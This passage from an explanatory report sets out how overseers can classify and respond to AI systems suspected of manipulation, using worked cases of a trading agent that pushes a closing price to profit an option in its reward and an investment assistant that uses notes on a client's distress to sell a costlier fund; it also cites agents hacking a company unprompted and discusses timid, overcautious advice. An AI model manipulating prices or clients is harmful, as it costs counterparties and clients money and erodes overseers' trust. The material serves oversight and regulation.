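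A company can also reward steering by choosing which assistant to keep. In Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's simulation, the recommendation systems learned from immediate clicks, but copies of the most successful systems periodically replaced the least successful. That selection favored systems whose users had become easier to predict. The researchers applied their correction to the score used for selection. Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a chatbot and release the most popular one. Han and colleagues recommend checking predicted hearts before each release, but only alongside tests of helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

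Suppose the fund company trains ten assistants with MONA, using an honest adviser as the approver. By chance, one of them mentions falls in the market a little more often than the others, and it sells more of the expensive fund. If the company keeps that assistant and repeats the process every month, its assistants will gradually come to frighten clients more, although no training run rewarded them for it.

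## How should an overseer classify a borderline sequence?

An overseer who finds a suspicious series of actions has to decide how to classify it and how to respond. An overseer who looks only at intent will wrongly clear an assistant that slants its advice for no discoverable reason, and one who applies a crude test of effect will wrongly condemn a pension fund that buys at the market close. Overseers can avoid some of these mistakes by asking about purpose and effect separately and recording both answers. The following classification combines the two tests, though no court or regulator has adopted it.

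| | Effect shown | Effect not shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose shown** | Manipulation | Attempted manipulation |
| **Purpose not shown** | Harmful steering without shown purpose | No finding |

An overseer has shown purpose if the system would have acted at a different time or in a different way had the suspect gain not been available. An overseer has shown effect if the series moved a person or a price further than the system's legitimate task required, and someone who had not agreed to this lost as a result or probably will. The pension fund also moves the price, but only as far as its purchase requires, so it stays out of the left column. Existing law draws the lines differently. The rule in *Phillips* could cover the whole top row, and European market law could cover the whole left column.

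"No finding" means that the overseer had the records needed to detect a purpose or an effect and found neither. If those records are missing, the answer is "undetermined." The answer can be undetermined for purpose but not for effect, or the reverse. For example, an overseer who cannot see a firm's options positions might establish the effect of its orders but not their purpose.

### The order of work

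1. Fix the boundaries of the sequence, meaning the dates, sessions, accounts and versions of the system that belong to it.
2. Collect the linked interests and the memory. These include options, commissions, stored notes, instructions and whatever the system's reward counts.
3. State the baseline.
4. Look for an innocent explanation of the timing and manner.
5. Test the effect.
6. Test the purpose.
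7. Decide, and write down what new fact would change the decision.

The overseer sets the boundaries and the baseline early because someone who has already seen the results can choose boundaries and a baseline that produce the expected answer. The overseer considers the innocent explanation before running the tests because it may show that the baseline was wrong. Testing effect before purpose lets the overseer start correcting a harmful system while still investigating why it acted, which takes longer. The overseer should test purpose even after finding no effect, since otherwise they would miss every failed attempt at manipulation.

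Later steps will sometimes reveal that an earlier one was mistaken. The overseer can go back, but should record what changed and why.

### Where a sequence starts and ends

The choice of which sessions to review can change a verdict even if nobody disputes the facts. Suppose the investment client had 30 earlier sessions with her assistant, while the market was rising, and the assistant mentioned fees in 20 of them and market falls in 3. Across all 42 sessions, it mentioned fees in 21 and falls in 11, so a reviewer might think it had leaned toward the cheap fund. In the last 12, it mentioned fees in 1 and falls in 8. The shorter period is the better choice because it covers the market fall, the saved note and her decision.

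Which accounts the overseer includes matters as much. The trading agent overpaid by $12,500 for its shares, and the firm's option gained $100,000 from the 50-cent rise in the close. If another desk at the firm had sold a contract that lost $150,000 from the same rise, the firm would have lost $62,500 across the three positions.

| Accounts included | Firm's gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Shares only | −$12,500 |
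| Shares and option | +$87,500 |
| Shares, option and the other desk's contract | −$62,500 |

Across all its accounts, the firm seems to have had no reason to push the price. But if the agent's reward counts the option and leaves out the other desk, the agent still gains by pushing it. The overseer should therefore judge the agent's purpose by the positions that count toward the agent's reward. The overseer also needs to know the holdings of anyone who instructs the agent, or it would miss a scheme like the one in *Mulheren*.

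The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, has run into the same problem. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) warns that some firms treat trading in many instruments and on many exchanges as one strategy, while others claim to have thousands. Supervisors then struggle to identify which strategy was responsible for abusive trading. ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective. This is close to using the agent's reward to set the boundary, though a firm can describe an agent's objective as "efficient execution" and reward it for something else.

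Updates to the system create another boundary problem. EU rules require firms to test a trading algorithm after every material change, and ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests only when a single update changes the agent's buying near the close by more than 10 percent. Twelve updates of 5 percent each would increase the buying by about 80 percent without a retest. If the firm instead compared each version with the last one it had tested, the second update would trigger a test, because two increases of 5 percent compound to 10.25 percent.

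Some sequences involve more than one firm. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes four layers of control: modules beside each model, controls at each firm, monitoring agents run by regulators, and independent audits. The regulators' agents would collect anonymized data from many firms. Regulators would need something like this to detect the coordinated bubbles in Goldstein's simulations, where each firm's records look innocent. They would also need a way to trace a pattern to particular agents, which anonymized data makes harder.

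### A verdict on the trading agent

Suppose the firm's compliance officer compares the agent's sixty purchases on the day the option expired with the quarter's 62 other trading days. The option began counting toward the agent's reward six weeks earlier, when the operations manager connected the accounts. As a baseline, the officer uses the same 50,000 shares bought evenly through the day. A client's order or a fund's need to match the closing price might explain the timing, but the officer finds no record of either.

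The firm's market simulator estimates that buying at an even pace would have raised the close by 10 cents. The late purchases raised it by 50 cents, and the extra 40 cents meant that the option's seller paid $80,000 more. On the other 62 days, the agent never bought more than 3,000 shares in the last half hour. When the officer simulates the expiry day so that the agent can't gain by moving the option's payout, the agent buys only 2,000 shares in that half hour. The officer has shown both effect and purpose, so he or she classifies the sequence as manipulation. This verdict covers only the agent's conduct, not whether anyone at the firm wanted a higher close.

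One overlooked order could reverse the verdict. Suppose an index had added the stock at that day's closing price, and one of the firm's funds, which tracks the index, needed 50,000 shares by the close. The simulation left out the fund's order because it reached the agent through a system the officer had not checked. With the order included, the agent buys 50,000 shares late in the day whether or not it can gain from the option. Spreading the purchases evenly over the day is also no longer the right baseline, because the fund could then pay a different price from the index. The verdict therefore changes to no finding.

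The officer was wrong to compare a real day with a simulated one. He or she would have caught the error by also simulating the day with the option's gain still in place, because the agent would have bought very little in that simulation too.

### A verdict on the investment assistant

For the client, the sequence starts with the note saved in session two and ends with the move after session twelve. The company earns an extra percentage point a year if she switches. The baseline is the same assistant without stored notes. Suppose the transcripts show that the assistant was first to raise market falls in five of the eight sessions. That would weaken the innocent explanation that she kept asking about them.

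Testing the effect requires more clients than the company might expect. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 clients switched with the notes and 24 of 100 without them. The 6-point gap is about one standard error for groups that small, so it could easily be luck. With 2,000 clients in each group, the same rates would produce a gap of more than four standard errors.

Suppose the company runs the larger trial, assigns clients at random and gets those rates. Independent advisers then judge that the expensive fund suits about 10 percent of clients in each group, and that nearly all of those clients switch with or without the notes. The extra switchers are therefore mostly people who will pay more for a fund that doesn't suit them, which is enough to show a harmful effect.

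The company also tests whether the steering is purposeful by reversing the commission, but the assistant still recommends the expensive fund just as often. The sequence therefore counts as harmful steering whose purpose has not been shown.

This verdict is about how the assistant treats clients in general. There is only about a one in five chance that the notes changed this client's decision, so whether they harmed her is undetermined.

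An earlier request from the user could reverse the verdict on her twelve sessions. Suppose she had told the assistant in session two that she sold everything in the last crash, and had asked it to save a note and keep reminding her how that felt. The reminders would then be part of the task she set, and an assistant that forgot her request would be a poor baseline for comparison. The overseer would make no finding of manipulation in her case, though the trial's result would still hold for everyone else.

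The verdict would be more serious if the overseer found that a product manager had written an instruction to mention past losses whenever a client hesitated, and that the slant disappeared without the instruction. This would show that the slant was deliberate. The overseer would then classify the sequence as manipulation, and the manager would have to explain the instruction.

### How much proof for which response?

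Barr and colleagues (2021), in *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, propose relying less on punishing bad intent after the fact and more on supervision in advance. They also favor a larger role for brokers as gatekeepers and lighter sanctions that carry a lower burden of proof. By the same reasoning, correcting or pausing an AI system should take less proof than blaming a person, because a mistaken correction usually does less damage than mistaken blame.

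A simple calculation makes this more exact. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is right, H the harm from failing to act if it is, and C the cost of acting if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when

p > C / (C + H).

Suppose stopping the agent's purchases near the close for one day would cost the firm $2,000 if it is innocent and save the option's seller $80,000 if the agent is manipulating the price. Stopping them is then worthwhile if the probability of manipulation is above 2,000 / 82,000, or about 2.4 percent. An alert from the conversation monitor described earlier would not meet even this low threshold, because fewer than one in a hundred of its alerts was real.

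If the agent was hedging a large position and a pause could cost $200,000, the threshold for pausing rises to 71 percent. Wrongly blaming a person could end their career and perhaps send them to prison. An overseer who thinks a wrongful conviction is nineteen times as bad as a wrongful acquittal needs to be at least 95 percent sure of the person's guilt.

| Response | What the overseer should be able to show |
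|---|---|
| Keep the records and investigate | A pattern without an obvious explanation |
| Pause or restrict the system | Enough suspicion to justify the cost of being wrong |
| Correct the system | A harmful effect, more likely than not |
| Make the firm repay the losses | A harmful effect and a reasonable estimate of its size |
| Fine the firm | A manipulative purpose within the firm, or a breach of a duty such as testing |
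| Blame a person | That person's own purpose or recklessness, to a high standard |

The investment firm should disconnect the option from the agent's reward at once and repay the $80,000. The fund company should stop its assistant from using notes about distress and let everyone who switched return for free, since nobody can tell which of them the notes persuaded.

Repayment is too weak a response to deliberate schemes. If a scheme earns $80,000 and the overseer catches one in four, a manipulator who only has to repay the money still makes $60,000 on average. The total cost of being caught would have to reach $320,000 to eliminate the expected profit. Temple Law School's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct* recommends stronger incentives and penalties so that financial intermediaries manage AI risks better. Barr and colleagues favor lighter sanctions, but an overseer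 can use both approaches by correcting unexplained harm with light sanctions and reserving large penalties for people who planned the harm or firms that ignored their duties.

### Who answers for the system

European, British and American regulators have said in the past year or so that firms' existing duties still apply when the firms use AI. ESMA's briefing is the most specific. An investment firm that uses someone else's trading algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the EU's algorithmic trading rules and must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, unregulated companies increasingly build and sell such algorithms. If the running case took place in the EU, the firm could not pass its duties to the vendor.

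The briefing also gives brokers the kind of gatekeeping role that Barr and colleagues want. A broker that gives clients direct electronic access to an exchange is responsible for their compliance and must apply its own checks to their orders, even if the clients have checks too. Firms must apply volume and value limits both to a large order and to the smaller orders they split it into. Under that rule, the agent's sixty purchases would count as one order of 50,000 shares if they came from a single parent order. However, ESMA's stated aim is to stop erroneous orders, and an order large enough to move a closing price can still be far too small to look like an error.

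The rule on material changes may be more useful against the trading agent. ESMA's examples of changes that may call for retesting include new data feeds and new access arrangements. Connecting the options account to the agent was arguably one of these. Firms must approve, timestamp and record every material change. If the firm has no record of approving or testing the connection, an overseer can establish a breach without proving that anyone wanted to manipulate a price.

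ESMA also expects firms to monitor their algorithms in real time. According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk function must do this, and an alert can lead the firm to stop using the whole algorithm. ESMA's briefing is not binding, but the EU rules it interprets are.

In *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets out what it expects of firms that use AI agents. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for the system, whether they built it or bought it. The FCA also pointed to its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial objectives. If the fund company were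 British, an overseer could apply that duty to the assistant's slant without asking whether anyone intended it. The FCA plans to keep assessing these services as they change, which suits a system whose slant builds up slowly.

American regulators have said less about who answers for an agent's conduct. *GenAI*, from FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, says existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, including the duty to have a reasonable system of supervision. FINRA published observations on AI agents in January 2026, and Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) lists agents that exceed their intended authority among the risks. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* mentions agents that execute trades with varying amounts of human oversight and asks firms for feedback to inform future guidance. In October, the head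 of the CFTC was still asking how the rules apply to software that trades for its users and who is accountable for it, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026).

Making someone responsible for an AI system does not tell them what adequate oversight requires. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that the FCA's findings on good practice in AI use, published shortly before its guidance on agents, do little to clarify what it expects. A senior manager at the fund company could know that she is responsible for the assistant and still not know how many client histories she has to read.

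### Timid advice and opaque systems

Correcting systems without proof of fault could discourage useful advice. Suppose 8 of every 100 clients hold an investment that doesn't suit them. A frank assistant persuades 6 of them to sell it, and a timid one persuades only 1. The company may prefer the timid assistant, because the 5 additional clients who keep the investment are unlikely to complain about advice they never received, while the frank assistant's advice gives the overseer something to investigate. Companies already have reason to be cautious because, as the FCA acknowledges, it can be hard to tell when a service needs authorization, especially if a language model relies on personal context. A company that fears its service might need authorization can keep its answers vague.

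An overseer can limit this damage by correcting how an assistant discusses a subject instead of discouraging the subject itself. The fund company's assistant could go on warning clients about market falls but stop using notes about their distress to time the warnings. The company should then test the corrected assistant on simulated clients who need a warning. If it used to warn 90 of 100 and now warns only 60, the correction went too far. A company may still fear that clients will cite the correction in a lawsuit. The overseer could state that a correction is not a finding of fault, though a court might not be bound by that statement.

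Requiring evidence of purpose creates the opposite danger, that a firm will escape blame by using a system nobody can inspect. Ropes & Gray (2026) say that intent to deceive is hard to establish when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern by itself. After OpenAI's agents hacked an outside company without human instruction, Joseph Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* what could replace a guilty state of mind if no person is behind a financial crime.

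The classification partly answers Joseph Hall's question. An overseer who can show a harmful effect can correct an opaque system and make the firm repay its victims without proving purpose. But if an opaque system tries to manipulate a price and fails, the overseer may never be able to prove the attempt.

The firm might also prefer not to have the evidence. If proof of manipulation costs it $320,000 and missing records cost $50,000, it saves money by losing the records. An overseer can reduce that temptation by making the firm bear the consequences of an undetermined answer. For example, an investment firm that won't run the link-removal experiment, or can't say what its agent's reward includes, could lose permission to use the agent near the close until it does. This would be hard on a small firm whose vendor refuses to explain the software, but ESMA already expects firms to secure enough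 access in their contracts to demonstrate compliance.
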